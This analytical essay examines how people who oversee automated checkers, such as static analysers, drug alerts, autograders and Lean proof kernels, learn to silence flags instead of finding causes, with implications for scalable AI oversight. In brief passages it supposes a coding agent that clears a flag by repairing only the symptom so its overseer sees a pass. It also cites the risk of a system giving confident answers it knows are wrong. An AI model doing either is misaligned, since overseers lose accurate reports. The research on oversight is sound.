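# How human overseers learn to satisfy automated checkers instead of understanding failures

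## What a checker reports and what the overseer still has to find out

Programmers run tools that look for likely bugs, hospitals use programs that look for dangerous drug combinations, and many universities use software to mark programming exercises. Each of these is a checker, an automated procedure that inspects work and returns a verdict, a score or a warning. The overseer is the person responsible for judging whether the work is acceptable. A warning gives the overseer a reason to find out what is wrong, but also a reason to make the warning go away, and a person can get very good at clearing warnings while learning little about what causes them. This is an old problem in software and medicine, and it matters more now because AI developers plan to supervise powerful systems through people who rely on checkers in much the same way.

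### One warning, four responses

*An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small Python program. Its class `Bag` has a method, `info`, that calculates an amount from a price and a discount. `PaperBag` is a kind of `Bag`, but its version of `info` also requires a coupon, which it subtracts. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for likely problems, gives a warning labelled `arguments-differ`. The warning is useful because code written for any `Bag` will supply only a price and a discount, and will crash when it is given a `PaperBag`.

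Suppose the team has set its build, the automatic process that assembles the program, to stop at any warning. The developer can get the build running again in at least four ways.

| Response | What the developer does | What happens to a call without a coupon | The warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause repair | Gives the coupon in `PaperBag` a default value of 0 | It works | Gone |
| Symptom repair | Gives the coupon a default value of `None`, Python's marker for "nothing here" | It still crashes, one line later, at the subtraction | Gone |
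| Suppression | Adds a comment telling Pylint not to report this warning here | It still crashes | Gone |
| Dismissal after finding the warning wrong | Searches the program, finds that every caller supplies a coupon, and adds the same comment | There is no such call | Gone |

The build passes in all four cases, and the build log shows no difference between them. The cause repair differs from the symptom repair by one word of code. The two comments are identical, although one developer has read every relevant call and the other has read none. Someone reviewing the log later would have to read the code to tell the repairs apart, and for the comments they would probably have to ask the developer.

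In the version Hu and colleagues print, the comment disappears once someone gives `Bag` an optional coupon of its own. `PaperBag` still requires its coupon, so the call without one would still crash. A reader could easily mistake the comment's removal for a repair. The example only illustrates how to trace such comments through a project's history, and the study's findings don't depend on it.

### Flags, passes and errors

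A checker's target is what it is meant to stand for, such as correct code, a safe prescription, or a student's grasp of a concept. A flag is a checker's report that something may be wrong, and a pass is its report that it found nothing wrong. Checkers rarely measure the target itself. Pylint, for example, compares two lists of inputs but doesn't test whether the program does its job. A checker can therefore flag work that has no fault, which is a false alarm, or pass work that has one, which is a missed fault.

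Precision is the share of flags that mark a real fault. If a tool raises 100 flags and 30 of them mark real faults, its precision is 30%, and an overseer would be right to dismiss the other 70. Without knowing the precision, one therefore cannot treat a large number of dismissals as evidence of carelessness. Precision also does not measure how many faults the tool missed. A tool that raised only one flag in a year, and raised it correctly, would have a precision of 100% even if it had missed almost every other fault.

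Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on what it is meant to detect. Pylint correctly reports that the two `info` methods take different inputs. The developer who checked every caller has shown that the difference does no harm in the current program, but a colleague who worries about callers added later could reasonably call the same flag correct.

### What it means to understand a failure

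Here, understanding a failure means being able to say why it happened, predict where else it will occur, and recognise it when the checker doesn't flag it. These abilities come in degrees, and another person could test them, unlike a feeling of having understood.

Cox (2008), in *Lessons from the Debian/OpenSSL Fiasco*, reconstructs how Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system, came to ship a broken random number generator from September 2006 until May 2008. Valgrind, a checker that watches how a running program uses memory, had been reporting that the encryption library OpenSSL used memory that had not yet been filled with data. The reports led to two nearly identical lines of code. OpenSSL could do without one of them, and already had a setting that switched it off to prevent warnings from a similar checker. The other line fed the generator its randomness. The Debian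 maintainer asked on the OpenSSL mailing list whether both lines could be removed, received two encouraging replies, and removed them, which broke the generator.

The warnings stopped, but the only ingredient that still varied at all unpredictably was the number that the operating system assigns to each running program. An affected machine could therefore produce only 32,767 different login keys of a given type and size. This was a silent defect, meaning a fault in work that passes every available check. Cox could not think of a plausible test on a single run that would have caught it, because each run's output looked perfectly random even though other people's machines were producing the same output.

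The maintainer told the list that he had "no idea" what the change would do to the generator, so he was hardly evading the problem, and Cox blames the process more than him. But he knew only where the warning appeared, not why. Some parts of OpenSSL deliberately passed on partly filled blocks of memory, on the theory that the leftover junk could do no harm. The person who first reported the warnings had a correct fix, but the maintainer rejected it because other parts of the code led to the same warning, and he concluded that the fault must lie in the line they shared.

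Once the overseer knows the cause, the same observation supports the opposite conclusion. If the cause is half-filled blocks, the shared line is not at fault, and the overseer should expect the warning from every part of the code that hands over such a block. The overseer can also look for other half-filled blocks in code that Valgrind did not run.

### Neighbouring problems

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated recommendation, or on the absence of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a doctor sees no alert on a new prescription and so does not check what else the patient takes. Alert fatigue is a reduced response to alerts that people attribute to their number or repetition, as when a doctor who has dismissed forty warnings since the morning dismisses the next one unread. Plain neglect, such as when a developer sees on Friday afternoon that the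 build has failed and goes home, requires neither explanation.

All of these people do too little with the checker, but an overseer who satisfies a checker without understanding the failure may do a lot with it. They may go through ten rounds of reading the flag, changing something and running the check again, then stop when it passes.

These problems overlap. Fatigue may start the habit of satisfying the checker, and someone who finally gets a pass and takes it as proof that the work is sound has slid into automation bias. The distinction is still useful for judging remedies. Fewer false alarms ought to help the tired doctor, but they would not help the developer who typed `None`, who gave full attention to a correct flag.

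### Whose work is under inspection

The evidence on how people deal with checkers comes largely from a few settings. One is static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it. Pylint, a typical tool, has about 450 kinds of warning. Teams commonly run such tools in every build, so the same warning reappears until somebody deals with it.

Prescribing alerts appear when a clinician orders a drug and the software finds a problem, such as a recorded allergy or a clash with another medicine. The clinician can change the order or override the alert and go ahead anyway. Many systems require the clinician to give a reason before overriding.

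An autograder runs a student's program against tests the teacher has prepared and returns a score, often within seconds. Many courses let the student revise and submit again.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided, usually by giving those people AI help. That help may be a critic, a model that lists faults in another model's answer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain Google DeepMind's view that developers should not rely purely on human overseers, because supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult and gets harder as the gap grows. Their plan for training a well-behaved model is to improve oversight first, then use that oversight to improve the model.

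Programmers, clinicians and students mostly face flags on their own work, whereas a person overseeing AI judges the work of a machine. The author of a program knows what it was supposed to do and remembers what has already failed, but the overseer of a coding agent comes to the work from outside. The overseer can also tell the agent to clear the flag. The agent then chooses whether to repair the cause or only the symptom, and the overseer sees only the pass. Overseers are supposed to want the truth rather than a mark, as a student does, though most also want to finish. Shah and colleagues list a further danger that has no close counterpart when people check their own code, in which a system's confident answers survive human scrutiny although the system has information showing that they are wrong.

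Findings from programmers, doctors and students therefore only partly apply to AI oversight. The Debian maintainer's case falls between these cases and AI oversight, since he was responsible for code that other people had written.

### When a pass does settle the matter

One kind of checker, the proof checker, comes close to guaranteeing what its pass is taken to show. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs, and its kernel, a comparatively small program, checks every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written in Lean follows from the definitions and axioms in use. Somebody who tries changes at random until Lean accepts one therefore has a proof, whereas a student who does the same with an autograder may well end up with a wrong program.

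The exception is a fault in the kernel itself. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean accepted it because of a programming error. An outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of a separate, unrelated error. The Lean developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a bug report, and Lean now comes with four additional kernels. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that one of them has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. Agreement among several kernels is about the strongest evidence a pass can give that a proof is valid.

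It is still a pass for the formal statement only. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means, and the kernel answers only the question of validity. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is trivially false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it would get through. Errors in the other direction, where the formal statement is easier than the intended one, are more treacherous, since a proof may then exist. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not even state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

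The slip can also happen before anyone opens Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that an AI system settled a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It quotes Terence Tao explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, so the problem as written followed from a known result.

Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement. In a benchmark of open conjectures from the research group Epoch AI, a mathematician reviews every machine-translated statement for faithfulness, and a proof checker then decides whether a submitted proof is valid. This review can take a lot of work. Xena describes a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and mentions no one who claims to have carefully checked the hardest ones.

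A pass shows even less when the checker tests something other than the work the overseer has to judge. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) consider an AI that translates a proof from ordinary prose into Lean. The AI can alter the argument until Lean accepts it, so Lean's acceptance does not show that the prose argument was sound. They report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The mismatch matters a good deal to a referee who has to decide whether the written paper is right, though hardly at all to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem holds.

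Understanding is a further step, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how large that step can be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the one in the library, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. This settled whether the hypothesis is true, but a few days later the mathematician Kevin Buzzard remarked, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

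Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and by that standard the kernel was checking the wrong thing. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls that belief "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the result and convinced himself.

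## When removing a flag costs less than finding its cause

Few checkers come as close to a guarantee as Lean does, so an overseer who clears a flag without understanding it usually takes a risk. That risk can still be sensible for the overseer, because flags are often wrong, causes can take hours to find, and someone else often suffers if the flag was right. A short calculation shows how a reasonable overseer can clear flags that their organisation would want investigated.

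### The overseer's sum and the organisation's

Suppose that investigating a flag takes $k$ minutes on average, including any repair, and that silencing it takes $s$ minutes, either by suppressing it or by repairing only the symptom. The flag marks a real fault with probability $p$. An unrepaired fault adds $L$ minutes of work later, and the overseer bears a share $b$ of that work.

If an investigation always finds the fault, the overseer expects to lose $k$ minutes by investigating and $s + pbL$ minutes by silencing. Silencing is therefore cheaper for the overseer when

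$$k - s > pbL$$

The organisation pays for the overseer's time and bears the whole loss, so silencing leaves it worse off whenever

$$k - s < pL$$

Suppose investigating a flag takes 30 minutes, silencing it takes 1 minute, and an unrepaired fault wastes 600 minutes, a tenth of them the overseer's. Let $p$ be the probability that silencing the flag leaves a fault unrepaired. Silencing saves 29 minutes but loses the overseer an expected $60p$ minutes, so investigating saves the overseer time only if $p$ is above 29/60, or about 0.48. The organisation's expected loss is $600p$ minutes, so it benefits from an investigation whenever $p$ is above about 0.05.

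If the probability that a flag is real is below 0.05, silencing it is better for both the overseer and the organisation. Above 0.48, the overseer investigates without prompting. Between these values, silencing the flag benefits the overseer but harms the organisation. If a flag has a one in five chance of being real, for example, the overseer saves 29 minutes by silencing it and expects to lose 12, while the organisation expects to lose 120. An overseer who knows these odds may still silence the flag.

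The numbers are invented, but the two thresholds always differ by a factor of $1/b$. For a programmer who will have to fix the fault personally, $b$ is close to 1 and the conflict nearly disappears. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, an account by the makers of the commercial bug-finding tool Coverity, describes build engineers at the other extreme. They run the tool every night but often aren't responsible for the code, and for many of them the only measure of success is that every tool finishes without reporting a failure.

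Cutting the investigation from 30 minutes to 10 lowers the overseer's threshold from 0.48 to 0.15. Adding a form that raises the time to silence a flag, $s$, from 1 minute to 5 lowers the threshold only to 0.42, and an overseer who still prefers to silence the flag now spends five minutes each time.

### Why better work makes flags less believable

An overseer who knows only that the checker raised a flag should take $p$ to be the checker's precision. Precision depends on the work as well as on the checker. Let $f$ be the share of work that is faulty, $h$ the hit rate (the share of faulty work that the checker flags) and $a$ the false-alarm rate (the share of sound work that it flags). Then

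$$\text{precision} = \frac{hf}{hf + a(1-f)}$$

Take a checker with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and run it on 10,000 pieces of work.

| | 10% of work is faulty | 1% of work is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on faulty work | 900 | 90 |
| Flags on sound work | 450 | 495 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Faulty work that passes | 100 | 10 |
| Share of passes that are right | 98.8% | 99.9% |

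The checker is equally good in both columns. Precision falls because there are fewer faults to find and slightly more sound work to flag by mistake. An overseer with a threshold of 0.48 investigates every flag in the first column and none in the second. The overseer stops investigating once the share of faulty work falls to about 5%, although the organisation would want investigations to continue until it fell below 0.3%.

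In the second column, silencing all 585 flags saves the overseer about 283 hours. The 90 faults left in place take up 900 hours, but only 90 of those hours are the overseer's. A team that has removed nine-tenths of its faults may therefore stop removing the rest at the point when its record looks best.

Precision is an average, however, and an overseer who can tell flags apart need not treat them alike. Suppose an experienced developer recognises 400 of the 585 flags as a known kind of false alarm and silences them. The remaining 185 flags include all 90 real faults, so their precision is 0.49, and the developer now has reason to investigate every one. This developer would look careless on a chart of dismissals, having silenced more than two-thirds of all flags.

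### What clearing flags teaches

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows $p$ and $L$, but real overseers have to estimate them from experience. That experience is lopsided because clearing a flag is rewarded immediately, when the build passes and the developer can go on, while a missed fault may appear months later, in a colleague's part of the program, or never.

Suppose that 15% of silenced flags pointed to real faults, and that the person who silenced them hears about one in ten of those faults. That person then hears about a fault for 1.5% of the flags they silence. After silencing forty flags, they have a better than even chance of having heard about no faults, and could reasonably feel that the policy is working.

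Silencing also removes the evidence that might correct this impression. Someone who silences a flag without investigating it sees the same thing whether the flag was real or false. If the checker's precision later rises, an overseer who no longer investigates has little chance of finding out. The first estimate may be wrong too, since people easily mistake a flag they don't understand for a false one. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes how this mistake made it easier for Coverity's users to dismiss the next flag.

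Overseers can develop a habit of learned checker-satisfaction, in which they keep clearing flags without looking for causes because doing so has always been worthwhile, whether or not it still is. The habit may well have begun as correct triage of flags from an unreliable checker.

### When a low flag count becomes the goal

Managers can strengthen the habit by judging people on their flags. This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* traces the best-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern. Her "target" is the number people try to reach, not what a checker stands for. A program's warnings may track its faults fairly well until someone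 tries to reduce them. Once a team has to reach zero warnings, it can do so by adding suppression comments without fixing the faults.

How much harm this does depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the goal $G$ as the measure $M$ plus a discrepancy $\xi$, and ask what happens to $G$ as somebody pushes $M$ higher. Pushing further is useless for the goal in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines the strong form as the case where the average of $G$, among outcomes with $M$ above some level $m$, falls to its minimum as $m$ rises.

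El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Roughly, outstanding scores still tend to come from outstanding work when huge gaps are rare enough, but the best scores come mostly from the gaps when they are common enough. The theorem carries over only loosely to flags, because a flag count can't fall below zero. Still, it suggests worrying most about checkers where an easy step, such as adding a suppression comment, gives a perfect result from any starting point.

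A designer who knows how easy the tricks are can allow for them. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study predictions about people who can alter the predictor's data at a known cost. For some kinds of cost, they show how to make predictions that manipulation doesn't spoil. The designer works out how people would respond to each candidate rule, then judges the rule on the altered data. A checker could similarly be judged by the flags that remain after overseers have silenced the ones they want to, but this is hard because few organisations know their own $s$ and $b$.

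The psychologist Donald Campbell added that the work itself can get worse along with the measure. Campbell (2011), first published in 1976, argues that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of his examples is the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. Some officers raised the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. Others let burglars have lighter sentences for confessing to additional unsolved burglaries. The researcher Campbell cites reports that in many cases the burglars had probably not committed them. Both practices made the rate misleading, but the second also made the outcomes less just. A symptom repair resembles the second practice because it adds misleading code to a program that was already faulty.

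Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal, though the anecdotes come from employment offices, Soviet factories and schools as well as the police. In one American experiment, schools paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on that test.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a formal reason for expecting this. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks and finds an hour equally tiring on any of them, so each extra hour goes to the task that pays the most. If the employer pays for one task and cannot measure another, the worker shifts effort from the unmeasured task to the paid one.

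In their example, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and a job done without it is worth nothing to the owner. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, leads the builder to spend no time on detail. On a fixed wage, the builder is still willing to work some hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the owner can ask for both. The fixed wage is therefore best, even though finishing on time is valuable and easy to measure.

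If a manager rewards cleared flags and has no measure of understanding, the overseer is in much the same position as the builder. But that result depends on clearing flags and understanding failures competing for time. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when effort on one task makes the other easier. A developer who understands why Valgrind is reporting unfilled memory can deal with the next ten reports quickly, so a reward for dealing with reports could encourage understanding. This works only as long as understanding is the fastest way to clear reports, which it rarely is when the developer can suppress them in a minute.

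### Answering alarms and trusting silence

An overseer has to decide how far to trust passes as well as flags. In human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, compliance means acting on an alarm, and reliance means taking no precautions while it is silent. Meyer set out the distinction in 2004 in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In principle, compliance should depend on precision, the share of flags that are right, and reliance on the share of passes that are right. These can move in opposite directions, as in the worked example, where precision fell from 0.67 to 0.15 as the work improved, while the share of passes that were right rose from 98.8% to 99.9%. An overseer who responded exactly to these figures would ignore more flags and trust more passes.

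Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

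In the group with false alarms, the alarm never missed a failure, so the students could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. But they steered worse while the alarm was silent than students with a perfect alarm did, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings, scoring 2.04 on a standard measure of this ability, compared with 2.61 for students whose alarm missed failures and 3.03 for students with no alarm. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance. Each group had about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

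An earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, also found that people adjusted only partly to how good a warning was, and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Neither result fits an overseer who only compares $p$ with a threshold.

The gauge experiment does not show that false alarms make overseers more vigilant. The students learned after every trial whether they had been right, and they earned bonuses for their own performance, so $b$ was close to 1. They had nothing equivalent to a suppression comment. Compliance is also too coarse a measure here, because a developer who finds the cause of a warning and one who types `None` both comply.

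### Telling the habit from its rivals

An overseer who clears many flags without investigating them may have learned to satisfy the checker. The overseer may instead be triaging rationally, weighing the odds and consequences each time, or may be tired or lack the skill to find the cause. Four tests should give different results depending on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | With more experience | If the overseer bears more of the loss | Without the checker | Actions the overseer promised |
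|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned checker-satisfaction | Silences more, even if precision is steady | Changes little at first | Finds few faults, even of kinds cleared many times | Often never happen |
| Rational triage | Silences more selectively | Investigates more at once | Still finds faults well | Usually happen |
| Fatigue | Silences more when flags pile up, and recovers after a lull | Changes little while the load is high | Does well when rested | Lapse mainly on busy days |
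| Lack of skill | Silences less after training | Spends longer but finds few more causes | Finds few faults, as before the checker arrived | Happen, but often don't work |

Clinical data show why the first test isn't enough without the others. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any one of them. Clinicians with more patients or more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six new reminders didn't decline over time. This looks more like overload than a gradual loss of interest, though Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

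They also found that clinicians accepted reminders less often when they received more repeats, meaning reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. Fatigue would explain this, but so would triage, because a repeated reminder often contains nothing new. Telling the two apart would require knowing which rejected reminders the clinicians should have accepted.

The second test is cleaner, at least in principle. An organisation could randomly choose some overseers to deal with any later failures themselves, then compare how they and the other overseers handle flags in the disputed range between 0.05 and 0.48. At $p = 0.2$, raising $b$ from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the overseer's expected loss from 12 minutes to 60, well above the 29 minutes that silencing saves. An overseer who calculated this would start investigating, while one acting from habit would probably keep silencing flags,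 at least until they had to deal with their first failure.

Removing the checker tests overseers' skill more directly, but someone must also have measured that skill before the checker was introduced. Otherwise, an overseer who has lost the ability to find faults looks the same as one who never had it.

The fourth test looks for nominal compliance, which means giving the response a checker demands without doing what it says. For example, a doctor might override a drug warning with the reason "will monitor" and then never order the blood test. One missing test proves little, because the patient may have stopped taking the drug or gone to another hospital. Those explanations are less likely if the doctor gives the same reason a hundred times and orders only three tests.

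### Norms, curiosity and other costs

The decision rule treats investigation as a pure cost, and for many people it isn't one. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* balances its complaints about indifferent users by remarking that for every one of them there is another who is eager to understand how the tool works. Professional norms matter too. A pharmacist may refuse to sign off a prescription with an unexplained warning even if nobody would ever find out. If signing off a flag unexamined feels as bad to an overseer as losing $m$ minutes, the overseer silences only when

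$$k - s > pbL + m$$

With the earlier numbers and a precision of 0.15, an $m$ of 20 minutes is just enough to make the overseer investigate.

The rule also covers only one flag at a time, although many flags may share a cause. If ten flags come from a single possible fault, silencing them takes 10 minutes and one investigation still takes 30, so the overseer's threshold falls from 0.48 to 0.33. The Debian maintainer faced a similar situation, in which warnings from several parts of OpenSSL had a common explanation. His case also shows that clearing a flag can create a fault where there was none, which the rule leaves out. And $L$ can be far larger than the overseer imagines, especially if the verdict is used to train a model that may repeat the fault.

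Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy their work enough to put in a certain number of hours without any reward. They assume, for example, that teachers would teach some higher-level thinking even if they weren't paid extra for it. This is why the builder on a fixed wage still attends to detail. The bonus does so much damage because it draws away hours that the builder would have spent on detail without extra pay.

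## Silencing warnings in static analysis

Programmers who silence a warning usually leave a record, because the suppression is written in the code and the project's history shows who added it and when. Researchers can therefore count suppressions across millions of lines of code. Finding out why developers added them is harder, because a developer can silence a warning without giving a reason.

### How a warning appears and disappears

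A static analyser checks a program's code for places that break a rule. One common rule is that a program must release every lock it acquires. A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The analyser finds each command that acquires a lock, follows the paths the program could take from there, and reports any path with no matching release.

A static analyser reports the file, line and kind of each warning. A developer can silence a warning with a suppression comment, which specifies a place and a kind of warning for the analyser to leave out. The comment can cover a line, a function or a whole file, and the more code it covers, the more likely it is to hide future warnings. A developer can also change the analyser's configuration, which affects the whole project, or edit the code until it no longer breaks the rule.

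Suppose an analyser warns about any function with a complexity above 4, where complexity is roughly the number of separate paths through the function. The developer could add a comment to suppress the warning, raise the limit to 10, or split the function into two pieces that always run one after the other. Splitting it brings each piece under the limit, but the change is cosmetic because a reader still has as much to follow. Raising the limit may well be the best choice, although it looks the most like cheating because it silences many functions at once. Hu and colleagues found this case in students' projects, where the default limit was 4, and note that the research literature proposes 10.

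### What suppressions hide

Hu and colleagues counted suppressions in 46 popular Python projects that use Pylint, totaling about 6.7 million lines of code. They found 7,357, or 1.1 per thousand lines. Fourteen projects had none, and Salt alone had 3,200. More than a third of the suppressions concerned conventions such as naming, about a tenth concerned possible bugs, and only 39 concerned security. The projects silence more warnings than this, because the count leaves out configuration files, which 26 of them also use to filter warnings.

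For ten of the projects, the researchers traced suppressions through up to 1,000 successive commits (saved sets of changes). The number of suppressions generally rose over time. A sudden jump usually meant that developers had gone through their warnings, fixed some and suppressed the rest, as when the developers of the dvc project added 55 suppressions in one commit. Sudden drops often came from deleting large amounts of code. A manager who took a rising count as a sign of neglect would therefore sometimes blame developers who had reviewed their warnings.

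The latest versions of the ten projects contained 1,873 suppressions, of which 952 (50.8%) hid no warnings. A developer might suppress a warning about a class named `code_reader`, later rename it `CodeReader` to follow Pylint's naming rule, and forget to delete the suppression comment. Another 99 suppressions stopped working because Pylint's developers had renamed the warning. The share that hid nothing ranged from 3 of 104 in one project to 136 of 138 in another, so the overall figure is a poor estimate for any particular project. It mainly shows that few people come back to check old suppressions, not that half were unnecessary when written.

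An old suppression can also hide new warnings. Among 1,537 suppression histories, Hu and colleagues found 59 cases in which an existing suppression came to hide more warnings than before, at least 184 in all. In one file, a comment near the top had hidden three warnings. It later hid 56 more, all about a different piece of data and at least 264 lines further down. Six of the 59 suppressions had been hiding nothing until the new warnings appeared.

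In 36 of the 59 cases, the person whose change triggered the new warnings was not the person who had added the suppression. These developers never saw the warnings, so they had no chance to dismiss them. Such cases made up only about 4% of the histories, but the harm from suppression falls on other people, and the developer who decides to silence a warning has little reason to consider it.

### Why developers suppress warnings

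To find out why developers silenced warnings, Hu and colleagues read commit messages and code changes, and wrote to 35 developers, 11 of whom replied. They also used reports from students who had to justify every warning they left in their projects. The table shows the two groups separately, with percentages for each calculated from the study's counts.

| Reason for suppressing | Open-source Python | Student Java and JavaScript | Both |
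|---|---|---|---|
| The warning was false | 31% | 38% | 34.4% |
| The developer agreed with the warning but chose not to act on it | 49% | 9% | 26.8% |
| The analyser was poorly configured | 0% | 38% | 21.1% |
| The message was misleading | 6% | 8% | 6.8% |
| The warning was right, but about code from outside the project | 4% | 8% | 6.1% |
| Unknown | 11% | 0% | 4.8% |

Most of these reasons are defensible. Developers don't need to fix code when the warning about it is wrong, and they often can't change someone else's code. Even the correct warnings they chose not to act on were mostly about style. One developer kept the function name `getvalue`, which Pylint flagged, because an outside library used the same name. Others left 21 methods undocumented because they thought the methods were already clear enough.

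The clearest failures of understanding are in the 6.8%, where the analyser had found a real problem but its message led the developer to think that nothing needed fixing. For example, some JavaScript code created objects without the keyword `new`, and the analyser recommended renaming the function instead of adding the keyword.

The groups differed greatly, which the combined percentages don't show. Poor configuration accounted for about a fifth of the total, but all of those cases came from the students' JavaScript projects. The open-source developers most often silenced a warning deliberately, after understanding it and agreeing with it.

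The suppressions people explained are reassuring, but those who silence a warning without reading it are probably the least likely to explain why. Hu and colleagues looked for reasons in commits whose messages mentioned "lint", a common name for this kind of tool, and about two-thirds of the developers they contacted did not answer. Hu and colleagues also excluded 34 of the students' 274 remaining warnings because the students had left them unfixed by mistake. That was sensible for a study of good reasons to suppress, but it removed some of the people who may have misunderstood a warning. The table therefore probably understates careless suppression, by an amount that nobody can work out from these data.

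In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied why developers silence warnings by examining the code instead of the developers' explanations. They searched the configuration files and in-code markers of 1,425 Java projects that used the analyser FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. Two of them then read the suppressed code for 368 configuration entries and 340 markers, and judged why someone had silenced each warning.

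Liargkovas and colleagues classed only 5% of the configuration entries and 4% of the markers as false positives. (One passage of the paper gives 13%, which doesn't match its table.) Much of the gap between these figures and the 34.4% that Hu and colleagues found comes from the labels. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for cases where the analyser recognised a pattern correctly but the pattern didn't matter, or where a repair wasn't worth the trouble. With that category included, the totals are 45% and 38%. On either count, the developer had little reason to change the code in more than a third of cases.

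The two studies differ more on correct warnings that developers put off. Liargkovas and colleagues put 27% of the configuration entries and 34% of the markers in this group, and judged that 96 of the 340 markers hid warnings that would have been easy to fix. Suppressing these still makes sense under the decision rule if typing a marker is quicker than even an easy repair and somebody else will deal with the consequences. Some developers may also have meant to come back later, but of the 23 commits removing suppressions that Hu and colleagues examined, only five came after someone had fixed the underlying problem. Nine removed the suppressions incidentally, as part of another change.

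Reading the code cannot show whether the person who postponed a repair understood the warning. Liargkovas and colleagues list poor understanding as one possible explanation, alongside lack of time and money, but they could not tell these apart. Their study also misses people who gave up on the tool, since someone who never runs an analyser has no warnings to suppress. They cite *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson and colleagues, 2013), which identified false positives as a key reason for avoiding such tools.

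### When users call a real fault false

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, the makers of Coverity recall programmers who confidently rejected correct warnings from their static analyser. To sell it, they would run it on a customer's code and present the results at a meeting soon afterwards. One programmer said that a loop always runs at least once. Another said that C allows a program to write one element past the end of an array and, after a heated argument, proposed that they agree to disagree.

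Coverity users commonly labelled a report false when they didn't understand it, and looked no further. Coverity kept its reports in a database and automatically applied the old label when the same report came up in a later run. This saved users from judging the same false alarm every night, but it also meant that a mistaken label worked much like a suppression comment.

In Coverity's experience, a false-positive rate above 30% easily led people to ignore the tool and overlook real bugs among the false reports. As they trusted it less, they labelled more of the complicated reports false, which lowered their trust further. The first few reports mattered most. The company aimed to keep false positives below 20% for its established checks.

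When users misunderstand reports, a tool can exceed such a limit even if its analysis is good. Suppose it produces 100 reports, of which 80 are real, and its users wrongly label a fifth of the real ones false. They will count 36 false reports when there are only 20. A better analysis would not help with the other 16, which is roughly why Coverity's makers stopped believing that technology alone could eliminate false positives.

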